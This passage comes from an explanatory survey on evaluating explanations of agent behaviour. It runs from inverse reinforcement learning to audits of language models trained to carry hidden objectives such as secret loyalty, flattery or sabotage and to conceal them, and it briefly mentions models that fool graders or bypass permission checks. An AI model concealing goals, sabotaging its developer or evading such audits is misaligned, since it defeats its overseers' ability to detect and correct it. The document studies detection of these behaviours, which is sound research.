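Suppose a battery charger is at the far end of the long corridor. Robot A gets a reward of 0.85 for entering that corridor and nothing for reaching the charger. Robot B gets 0.94 for reaching the charger one step later, which is worth 0.85 at a discount factor of 0.9. If λ is 1, both robots take the long corridor 70% of the time. Now suppose somebody moves the charger to the end of the short corridor.

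| Position of the charger | Robot A takes the long corridor | Robot B takes the long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| End of the long corridor | 70% | 70% |
| End of the short corridor | 70% | 30% |

Cao and colleagues proved that if an observer knows an agent's policy in two environments that differ enough in where actions lead, only one reward fits both, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a single agent would be enough if its environment changes over time and it adapts.

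A tester who can choose the environments needs only a few to identify an agent's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that observing the agent in well-chosen environments removes all but harmless ambiguities, such as whether the reward is counted in points or tenths of a point. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a roughly fixed number of environments.

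This is the formal case for testing explanations in edited situations, but it depends on strong assumptions. The observer has to know both policies completely and, in Cao and colleagues' version, also how random the agent is and how much it discounts the future. Most importantly, the agent has to be good at achieving its goals.

### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that last assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy:

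p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if that planner ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. Four very different accounts therefore fit the behavior of a robot that goes around crowds.

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid people | Well |
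| To run into people | So badly that it always does the opposite of what it should |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the actions it takes | It picks the largest immediate reward |

More environments won't help here, since all four robots do the same thing in every corridor anyone could build.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second account, even though it seems absurd. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. Any account that fits the robot contains enough information to work out the robot's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The third account adds only a line or two to that program ("ignore the reward and do this"), which makes it about as simple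 as an account can be. The second account differs from the first by only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one inside the planner, so their programs are about equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person would be longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. They offer this claim about length as a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. But the trick with the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show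 that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

All four accounts predict the same actions, so they score the same on every measure based on prediction. That is fine if forecasts are all anybody wants, but the accounts' predictions differ once someone changes the planner. Better route-planning software would make the first robot avoid people more skilfully, but would send the second into the crowd. Armstrong and Mindermann had a related worry about machines that infer what people want and then act on it.

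They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but people must share some of them, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that the agent acts well apart from random slips. This assumption fails when the errors are systematic. If a mistake in the robot's map sends it down the same dead end every day, a method that assumes random slips will infer that the robot prefers the dead end.

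A language model's common sense about motives consists of such assumptions, and a tester must know the agent's real reasons to show where those assumptions make the model's explanation wrong.

### Agents whose reasons are written down

The practical answer is to write the agent by hand. If the program tells a robot to visit every room before it clears any rubble, then that instruction is the reason it walks past the rubble. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, did this for a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A medic and an engineer move around a grid of 20 rooms. Victims may lie under rubble, which the engineer has to clear before the medic can reach them. The pair follow one of three policies:

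- *Search* agents explore every room before they clear rubble or treat victims.
- *Rescue* agents clear rubble and treat victims as they find them.
- *Fixed* agents ignore all of this and walk a set pattern.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the explainer and gave it a summary of the policy's behaviour near the current state. To make the summary, they first trained a *decision tree* to copy the policy. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They trained it on both states the original agent reached and states the tree reached when it was in control, so that small copying errors wouldn't build up.

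They then ran the current state through the tree and kept only the questions and answers that led to the chosen action, called the *path*. A Search agent's path consists largely of checks on whether rooms have been explored, while a Rescue agent's includes checks for rubble. They used a template to turn the path into text and gave it to GPT-4, along with a description of the mission, an explanation of what a path is, some worked examples and the action to explain.

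For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote some explanations from a sample of the policy's states and actions instead of the path, and others without any behaviour data.

### Same move now, different move next

The most revealing tests used what Zhang and colleagues call *ambiguous states*. In such a state s, the Search and Rescue policies choose the same action, but in the state s′ that follows they choose different ones:

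π_search(s) = π_rescue(s), but π_search(s′) ≠ π_rescue(s′)

In one example the engineer moves east. A Search engineer would do this on the way to an unexplored room and a Rescue engineer on the way to some rubble, so an observer has to see the next move to tell which one it is.

A human expert judged whether each explanation named the agent's strategy and its exact goal, such as the room it was heading for. GPT-4 then used its own explanation to predict the agent's next action.

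| Agent | What GPT-4 received | Strategy right | Exact goal right | Next action right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Rescue | States and actions | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Rescue | No behaviour data | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Search | Path | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Search | States and actions | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Search | No behaviour data | 0% | 0% | 30% |

GPT-4 never identified a Search agent's strategy without the path. Zhang and colleagues found that it assumed the agent was rescuing, as most people would expect of an engineer on a rescue mission. That assumption also explains why GPT-4 scored well in the Rescue rows without behaviour data, so those scores can't reflect anything it learned from the agent's behaviour.

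Testing only Rescue agents would have given next-action scores of 85%, 80% and 80%, which might have suggested that the explainer's information hardly mattered. Averaging over both agents would also hide the problem, but less completely. It is better to report each policy's scores separately and focus most on the policy whose behaviour is least expected.

Raw states and actions ought to contain some evidence that an agent keeps walking past rubble, but GPT-4 evidently didn't use it. A newer model might, so the test is worth repeating with one.

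Even when given the path, GPT-4 named a Search agent's exact goal in only 35% of ambiguous states. It generally identified that the agent was exploring, but not which room the agent was heading for. Scorers should mark "it is searching" and "it is heading for the room in the north-east corner" separately, because the first can be right when the second is wrong.

### Right about the move, wrong about the reason

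GPT-4's accuracy at prediction and explanation differed most clearly for the Fixed agents. Given raw states and actions, it predicted 65% of their next moves, but it named their strategy in only 5% of cases and never gave a correct reason for the predicted move. The agents mostly walked north and south, and GPT-4 detected this pattern but not that they were ignoring the mission. Given the path, it named the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted only 40% of next moves. Ranking the two sets of explanations by next-action accuracy would therefore favor the set that rarely identified the strategy.

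Something similar happened with Rescue agents about to reach their goal. Explanations based on the path were right about the strategy and the goal every time, but GPT-4 correctly predicted only 40% of the next actions from them, compared with 75% using states and actions and 65% using no behaviour data. The path covers the current decision, which ends once the agent has cleared the rubble it was heading for, so the low score reflects a badly chosen question more than a bad explanation. For Search agents in the same position, next-action accuracy was 80%.

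Zhang and colleagues also counted invented facts in the explanations and found that these did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the predictions. Similarly, dropped minus signs seldom made a prediction wrong in MountainCar.

Each percentage in these comparisons comes from only 20 cases, ten for the medic and ten for the engineer. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%, and 0 out of 20 with a rate of up to about 16%. The difference between 90% and 0% is much larger than this uncertainty, but the difference between 85% and 80% amounts to a single answer. The same paper's study with volunteers, in which the path-based explanations also improved people's predictions, used the same search-and-rescue mission.

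The method also had an advantage here because the agents' policies were rules written by people. A decision tree is a set of rules too, so it could probably copy roughly how the agents decided as well as what they did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with a trained neural network, nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the agent's actual decision process. They reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, as when people explain what a pet is doing. That is reasonable for someone planning around a robot, but less so for an engineer who wants to repair it.

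### Language models with a planted objective

Nobody can write a language model's policy by hand, so researchers train a model to have a known tendency and ask an investigator to find it. The reasons for the model's behavior are less certain than in the search-and-rescue grid because, as with the three Crafter policies, the researchers know what the training encouraged, but the model may have learned something else.

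*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses at the behaviour. Another language model decides whether any of the ten is right. The investigator makes 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

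| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool raised success by more than 20 percentage points, and two of the others lowered it. This gain came from the helper, since the same technique without one scored about the same as chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. The investigator called the tool too rarely, couldn't pick out the relevant part of the output, or didn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. The models that knew Mary hadn't seen the mould but mispredicted what she would do similarly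 failed to use what they knew.

Success also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With the Petri records, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. An average over 14 behaviours is therefore a poor predictor of how well an investigator will do on a new one.

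Allowing ten guesses is generous. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right 40% of the time, a higher success rate than the investigator achieved with chat alone. A useful baseline would be ten guesses from a model that knows the kinds of behaviour researchers tend to plant but has never questioned the target. Scoring the first guess separately would also help, because someone given ten explanations, nine of them wrong, still has to find out which one to believe.

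Many of the planted behaviours are also not reasons. An investigator who reports that a model flatters users has described what it does without explaining why. Secret loyalty to a country is closer to an objective, but an investigator who notices that a model praises one government would still need further tests to tell loyalty from, say, the effect of training texts that favour that government.

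Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so an investigator that always reports one is never penalised for it, but false accusations matter outside the laboratory. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, that included three models that had learned to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier.

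The earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that uncovered a model's hidden goal, an auditing challenge its developers had previously given to teams of human researchers. In one example, the agent looked at the model's internals, hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then checked whether it did.

### Are planted reasons like ordinary ones?

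Researchers usually plant a single objective, which they can state in a sentence and have added recently to an otherwise finished model. The tendencies a model picks up in ordinary training have probably developed together over a long period, and a sentence may not be able to describe any one of them accurately.

Planted behaviour may also leave an unusually simple trace in a model's parameters. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviours using Model Diffing* compares the parameters before and after the extra training that plants a behaviour, and finds that much of the behavioural change lies along one dominant direction in the difference. An investigator with both versions can use this, but for a tendency that developed gradually in ordinary training, there may be no "before" version to compare.

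The strongest reason for caution comes from *AuditBench* itself. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on documents that describe how a fictional model behaves and others on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. The behaviours were much easier to find in the models trained on documents, where the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs with the best tool. The tool helped far less on the models trained on conversations, and most of its benefit disappeared in the hardest versions. If the method of planting matters this much, nobody can say how easy a naturally acquired tendency would be to find.

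The planted reason is also somewhat unclear. All 56 models are given instructions that identify them as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant. One of them might flatter a user because it has come to favour flattery, or because it has learned that PRISM-4 flatters users. The training would count as a success either way, and the benchmark's answer key doesn't distinguish the two reasons. A tester could try the same model without the PRISM-4 instructions. If the flattery stopped, the second reason would look more likely, although a model that favoured flattery only when given those instructions would also stop.

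These doubts weaken the evidence from a good score much more than the evidence from a bad one. GPT-4 failed to recognise Search agents, which follow a simple rule, and an explainer that makes such a mistake gives us no reason to trust it on an agent whose rules are unknown. A good score is stronger evidence if the explainer can find the same objective planted in several different ways, and if it also reports finding nothing in a model with no planted objective.

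## What the explainer is allowed to see

GPT-4 recognised the Search agents' strategy only when it could read the path through a decision tree, so an explainer's score means little without a list of what the explainer could see.

If a language model chooses the delivery robot's route, an outside explainer could draw on several sources of evidence, listed here roughly by how much access they require.

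| Input | What it would contain for the robot | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Outward behaviour | The routes it took | Its habits |
| Full transcript | Every camera report and message it received, and its replies | What it had been told when it chose |
| Written reasoning | "The short corridor is busy, so I'll go round" | The reason it gives for itself |
| Activations | The numbers the model computed internally while choosing | Things it registered but didn't write down |
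| Experiments | Permission to run it again without the crowd | Whether the crowd made a difference |

### Adding one input at a time

To measure what an input adds, a tester can have the same explainer write one explanation with the input and one without it. The same predictor then uses each explanation in the same test situations:

value of an input = accuracy with the better-informed explanation − accuracy with the other one

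The predictor shouldn't see the input itself, because it could then use it without the explainer's help. The input's value also depends on what the explainer already has. Activations might help an explainer that knows only the robot's routes, but add nothing for one that has the transcript. Extra material can sway an explainer just by being there, so a useful control is to give it the same amount of material from the wrong occasion, such as activations from a different morning. If the explainer may run experiments, as the one with the driving simulator could, the tester also has to stop it from running the test situations.

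In a related comparison, Mayne and colleagues gave some predictors only the new question and gave others one of the target's earlier answers and its explanation as well. The extra information helped most in predicting Qwen 3 0.6B, which gives the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so one past answer is nearly enough to predict the rest.

### How CHIVE finds causes by experiment

*Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, contains the most thorough test of activations as an input. It describes CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and runs experiments to find the cause.

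CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a target model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, treating "max" as the upper limit.

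The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting a new batch of responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. To keep the measurements comparable, a separate model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, in this case whether the response gives the wrong range.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
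| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what max and min do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The investigator concluded that misleading parameter names caused Gemma's error. It ruled out the surrounding code because the error was just as common without it. In the last step, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation on a scale from 1 to 10, and the evaluation keeps only investigations with an average score of at least 8. An investigation costs about two dollars, so experiments are a fairly cheap way to find the cause when somebody can rerun the target.

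### Why the outcomes are the answer key

CHIVE produces a written explanation and a set of measured outcomes, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the outcomes to score other systems. The explanations are often compelling, but a language model, Opus, wrote each one from a dozen or so experiments, and the researchers expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. Scoring other systems against them would reward agreement with Opus, even where Opus is wrong. The measured drop in Gemma's wrong responses from 26 to 1 holds whether or not Opus understood the reason. A weaker model in Opus's place would choose less interesting edits, but the outcomes would be just as valid.

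When a language model compared free-form explanations with the investigator's, its judgments were unreliable. Explanations often named something close to the real cause without quite matching it, and long ones could score well by listing many guesses.

The test therefore consists of claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. Claims in between are left out so that small random differences don't decide the answers. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an idea the investigator thought was worth testing.

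CHIVE produced 4,433 claims for Gemma. The researchers balanced true and false claims and removed those with vague causes, results that didn't repeat, or edits that changed several things at once, leaving 1,294. The test therefore over-represents behaviours with clear causes, although the main result was the same on the full set.

### Activations added nothing to the transcript

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations. Each tool had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier work.

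An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes the activations at a chosen word or part of a word in ordinary prose. It is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct those activations. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features, each with a short label. Only a few features are active at once.

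The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
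| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings. This is strong evidence that these predictors couldn't use the tools for this task. But the predictors got the tools' output directly, so the experiment didn't test whether a separate explainer could turn that output into a better explanation.

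The tools did change the predictors' answers. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that can write and models that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction.

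In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default value for an unrelated tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

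The researchers' main explanation is that the tools' output describes the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the relation between them. They checked 479 true claims and found the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only three cases. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but nearly all the information they carried was already apparent from the transcript. The tools also made the predictor more inclined to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. With the autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

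### Whether activations help with serious misbehaviour

Karvonen and colleagues caution that the tools may help more in safety audits than they did on CHIVE. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool its grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which could make its activations easier to interpret. Auditors also tend to ask what a model believed, such as whether it knew its code hid misconduct, rather than which edit would have changed its behaviour.

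But the researchers point out that a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. Learning that a model thought its bypass of a permission check was legitimate is reassuring only if it wouldn't have bypassed the check without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence, which seems right. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own audits, so they had little incentive to find that the tools didn't help.

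The tools' earlier success with planted behaviours may also have been a result of the planting. Extra training can make an idea appear in the activations when nothing in the prompt would explain it, so an investigator can look for the idea that doesn't fit. The cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, as the parameter names were for Gemma, so we would expect to find it in the activations too.

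Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a task on which activations did help, at least for a weak model. They had Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently contained information that was missing from Qwen's direct answers. However, Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was in either condition. An explainer much stronger than its target may be able to infer from the transcript most of what the activations would reveal.

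In another of their tests, a judge used the descriptions to determine whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Better autoencoders improved results on most tasks but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better tools of this kind won't help much with why-questions.

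The tools are often defended as a way to suggest ideas for someone else to test, so they should at least be compared with plain guessing. Karvonen and colleagues took four published examples, described each behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In one example, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly prepared training data. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every example. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models.

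### What a model's written reasoning adds

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an explainer may be allowed to read it. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning visible, the predictor scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the earlier tests. The reasoning probably helped, but the two scores come from different sets of claims. A cleaner comparison would test the predictor on the same transcripts with and without the reasoning.

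One of their cases shows how such reasoning can mislead. Qwen had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Position had mattered far more than the reasoning suggested, so an explainer that repeated Qwen's stated reason would have been wrong.

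In another case, the user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and Qwen wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. Nothing in its reasoning was false, but in 27 of 30 samples it didn't mention how Qwen would portray him, which was the decision that needed explaining.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and that some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

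Models differ widely in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing individual reasoning steps, counting a step as necessary if the answer changed without it. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. When the figure is low, an explainer can't assume that the written steps produced the action. A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning is false, though, because the remaining steps may imply the missing one, or the question may be easy enough to answer without any.

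Length may also be a problem. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the Qwen reasoning that proved less useful than the final explanations averaged 722 words, while the explanations averaged 135.

### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's measured outcomes can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 claims each. Each model saw one of its own transcripts and had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. On new investigations, including some whose prompts came from a different source, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score.

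The training also helped in a setting it hadn't covered, where the prompt contained a hint and the model had to say whether it would have answered differently without it. The hint was either the user's opinion on who was to blame in a dispute or a cue attached to a quiz question, such as a professor's supposed answer. The approximate accuracies below are calculated from the published true and false positive rates, giving equal weight to cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't.

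| Who predicts | Opinion, Qwen3-8B | Quiz cue, Qwen3-8B | Opinion, Qwen3.5-397B | Quiz cue, Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| The model after training | 87% | 65% | 56% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8, from the transcript | 78% | 83% | 65% | 80% |

Before training, neither model distinguished cases where the hint had mattered from cases where it hadn't. Qwen3-8B almost always said that it had, and the larger model almost always said that it hadn't. After training, the only result that beat Opus was Qwen3-8B's on the opinions.

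Opus's performance as an outside explainer depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked why the model had given its verdict on a dispute, Opus attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, including the half of cases in which removing the opinion would have changed little. Yet it was right 78% of the time about Qwen3-8B when asked whether removing the opinion would change the answer. Opus could often tell when the opinion mattered, but its explanations didn't reflect this. Asking a language model what would have changed an action may therefore work better than asking why the action happened.

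### Another model's reasons for the same answer

If a model has information about itself that outsiders can't get, its explanations of its own answers should be better than anyone else's. The table gives the normalised simulatability gains from Mayne and colleagues' swap test, which replaced the model's own explanation with one of the same answer from a different model family. The predictors came from families other than the explainer's, in case a model can use explanations from its own family more easily.

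| Target's family | Its own explanation | Other families' explanations | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is small but consistent. It can't come entirely from access to private reasoning, because the Gemma models don't write any. When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reasoned, the advantage didn't grow steadily with the amount of reasoning.

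In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the follow-up question, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given GPT-5.2's explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

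But Claude was explaining its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's. The 28% to 33% is therefore what an outside explainer can achieve when it knows only one of the target's answers. An outsider that had read a hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might have noticed how much weight the model gave to length of service, and could have done better.

A model can also have this advantage without observing its own workings. A model that gives length of service a lot of weight when it answers may write a lot about it for the same reason. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a study of judgments about language in which models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves came largely from similarity between models.

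A stricter test trains a second model on the same evidence about the target. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues note that a model could do this by working out internally what it would answer and reporting the result. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of test with CHIVE's claims, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or that their varied data would have to be much larger for it to appear.

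*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a different sign of self-knowledge. Training a model to explain itself slightly changes its behaviour, so the training answers, which describe the original model, no longer match its behaviour exactly. The trained model nevertheless described its new behaviour better than it described the original model's.

An outside explainer therefore seems to lose little by lacking self-knowledge, at least when both it and the target are language models.

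### Poker players who state their reasons and beliefs

The swap test involved single answers, but *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected several kinds of evidence about agents that act over time and against each other. Language models played Texas Hold'em poker, in which players bet on hidden cards while shared cards are revealed in stages. Before each move, an agent wrote a short explanation and committed to an action. It also kept a profile of every opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. Afterwards, an outside language model and a rule-based program audited the decision using facts from the game, such as the agent's chance of winning and the cost of staying in.

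Before any shared cards were dealt, the audit counted most of the agents' explanations as faithful. After the first shared cards, it counted far more of them as rationalisations, and the proportion stayed similar in later stages. Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity makes explanations less faithful. But the audit counted an explanation as faithful if it agreed with the action and the facts of the game, whether or not it gave the agent's real reason. An agent that misjudges its chances, states that misjudgment and bets accordingly has given its real reason, yet the audit could count its explanation as unfaithful.

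The opponent profiles offer better evidence because the researchers edited them. They raised or lowered one trait score, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and ran the decision again 50 times for each model and direction. The action changed in about 26% of cases for aggressiveness and 27% for risk tolerance, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. The profiles therefore influenced play, so an explainer that could read them would have relevant information that the moves alone might not reveal.

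It would still have to interpret them carefully. Some opponents followed fixed strategies, so the researchers could check whether the agents ranked them correctly. The models' assessments soon agreed on aggressiveness, which is visible in the betting, but still differed on risk tolerance, apparently because the models interpreted the term differently.

The outside auditors were weaker. Their ratings of the agents' explanations correlated only modestly with the rule-based program's ratings of the agents' decisions (0.29 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). The program never read the explanations, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the auditors could recognise a true reason.

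These comparisons show where the agents' explanations, beliefs and actions disagree, but a tester would have to vary the explainer's inputs to find out how much each helps. One explainer could receive only the betting record, another the record and the agent's explanations, and a third the opponent profiles as well. The same predictor would then use each explainer's account to forecast the agent's moves in new hands, including some in which the tester had edited a profile.

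## Checking explanations of long agent runs against the log

A language-model agent that books a trip may search a dozen websites, fill in forms and pay. Unlike with a game-playing policy, testers can seldom edit one of those steps and run the agent again, because seats sell out, prices change, and a rerun could repeat the payment. The model also makes some of its choices at random, so even an unedited rerun may soon diverge from the original. CHIVE could send Gemma the same prompt 30 times because the prompt contained the whole situation, but much of a booking agent's situation is stored on computers the testers don't control.

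The log is also too long for most people to read. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 logs of failed runs. That is almost half an hour per log, although many of the runs had no more than ten steps. People will usually read an explanation instead, and they won't notice if it gets the events wrong.

A tester can catch errors about what an agent did, without rerunning the agent, by looking for a log entry that supports each factual statement in the explanation. For example, an explainer might write that the agent "compared three airlines and chose the cheapest" when the log contains a single search on one airline's site. The explanation is then wrong about what the agent did, and there is no point in asking whether price was the real reason.

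### Writing the explanation from a checked report

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns the log into a structured report and then writes the explanation from the report. It first converts the log into a uniform list of steps, each with an action and what the agent observed. It keeps what the agent typed into a tool separate from what the tool returned.

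A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time. "Book a flight to Lisbon on 14 May for under €200" has three, for the destination, the date and the price. At each step, the report marks three things about each requirement as either satisfied or open:

- *Commitment* is whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met.
- *Internal evidence* is support from the agent itself, such as its notes or what it typed into a tool.
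- *External evidence* is support from outside, such as a web page or an error message.

The language model proposes these entries and must cite part of the log for each one it marks as satisfied. An ordinary program then discards any proposal with a missing or unsuitable citation, such as the agent's own note offered as external evidence. An optional check tests whether the cited text implies the requirement. Fixed rules turn the three values into a label, and a language model writes up the result, using only what is in the report.

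*TraceSIR* (2026), a related system for engineers, also condenses logs before reporting on them. It uses language models for the condensing, the diagnosis and the report, so an early mistake could affect every later step.

### A flight booked without checking the date

In an invented example, the agent types "Lisbon" into an airline's search box and gets a list of flights with destinations and prices but no dates. It books one for €180. The site had filled in 15 May by default, so the flight leaves a day late.

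The destination has both kinds of evidence, because the agent typed it and the results page showed it. The price has external evidence. The agent booked as if the date were right, but nothing in the log supports it, so the date gets the label "ungrounded". The explanation can then include the fact that the agent booked the flight without any confirmation that it left on 14 May.

The table gives all eight combinations for the date, with the method's labels.

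| Agent's next action | Its own notes or input give 14 May | The website gives 14 May | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | yes | yes | Fully grounded |
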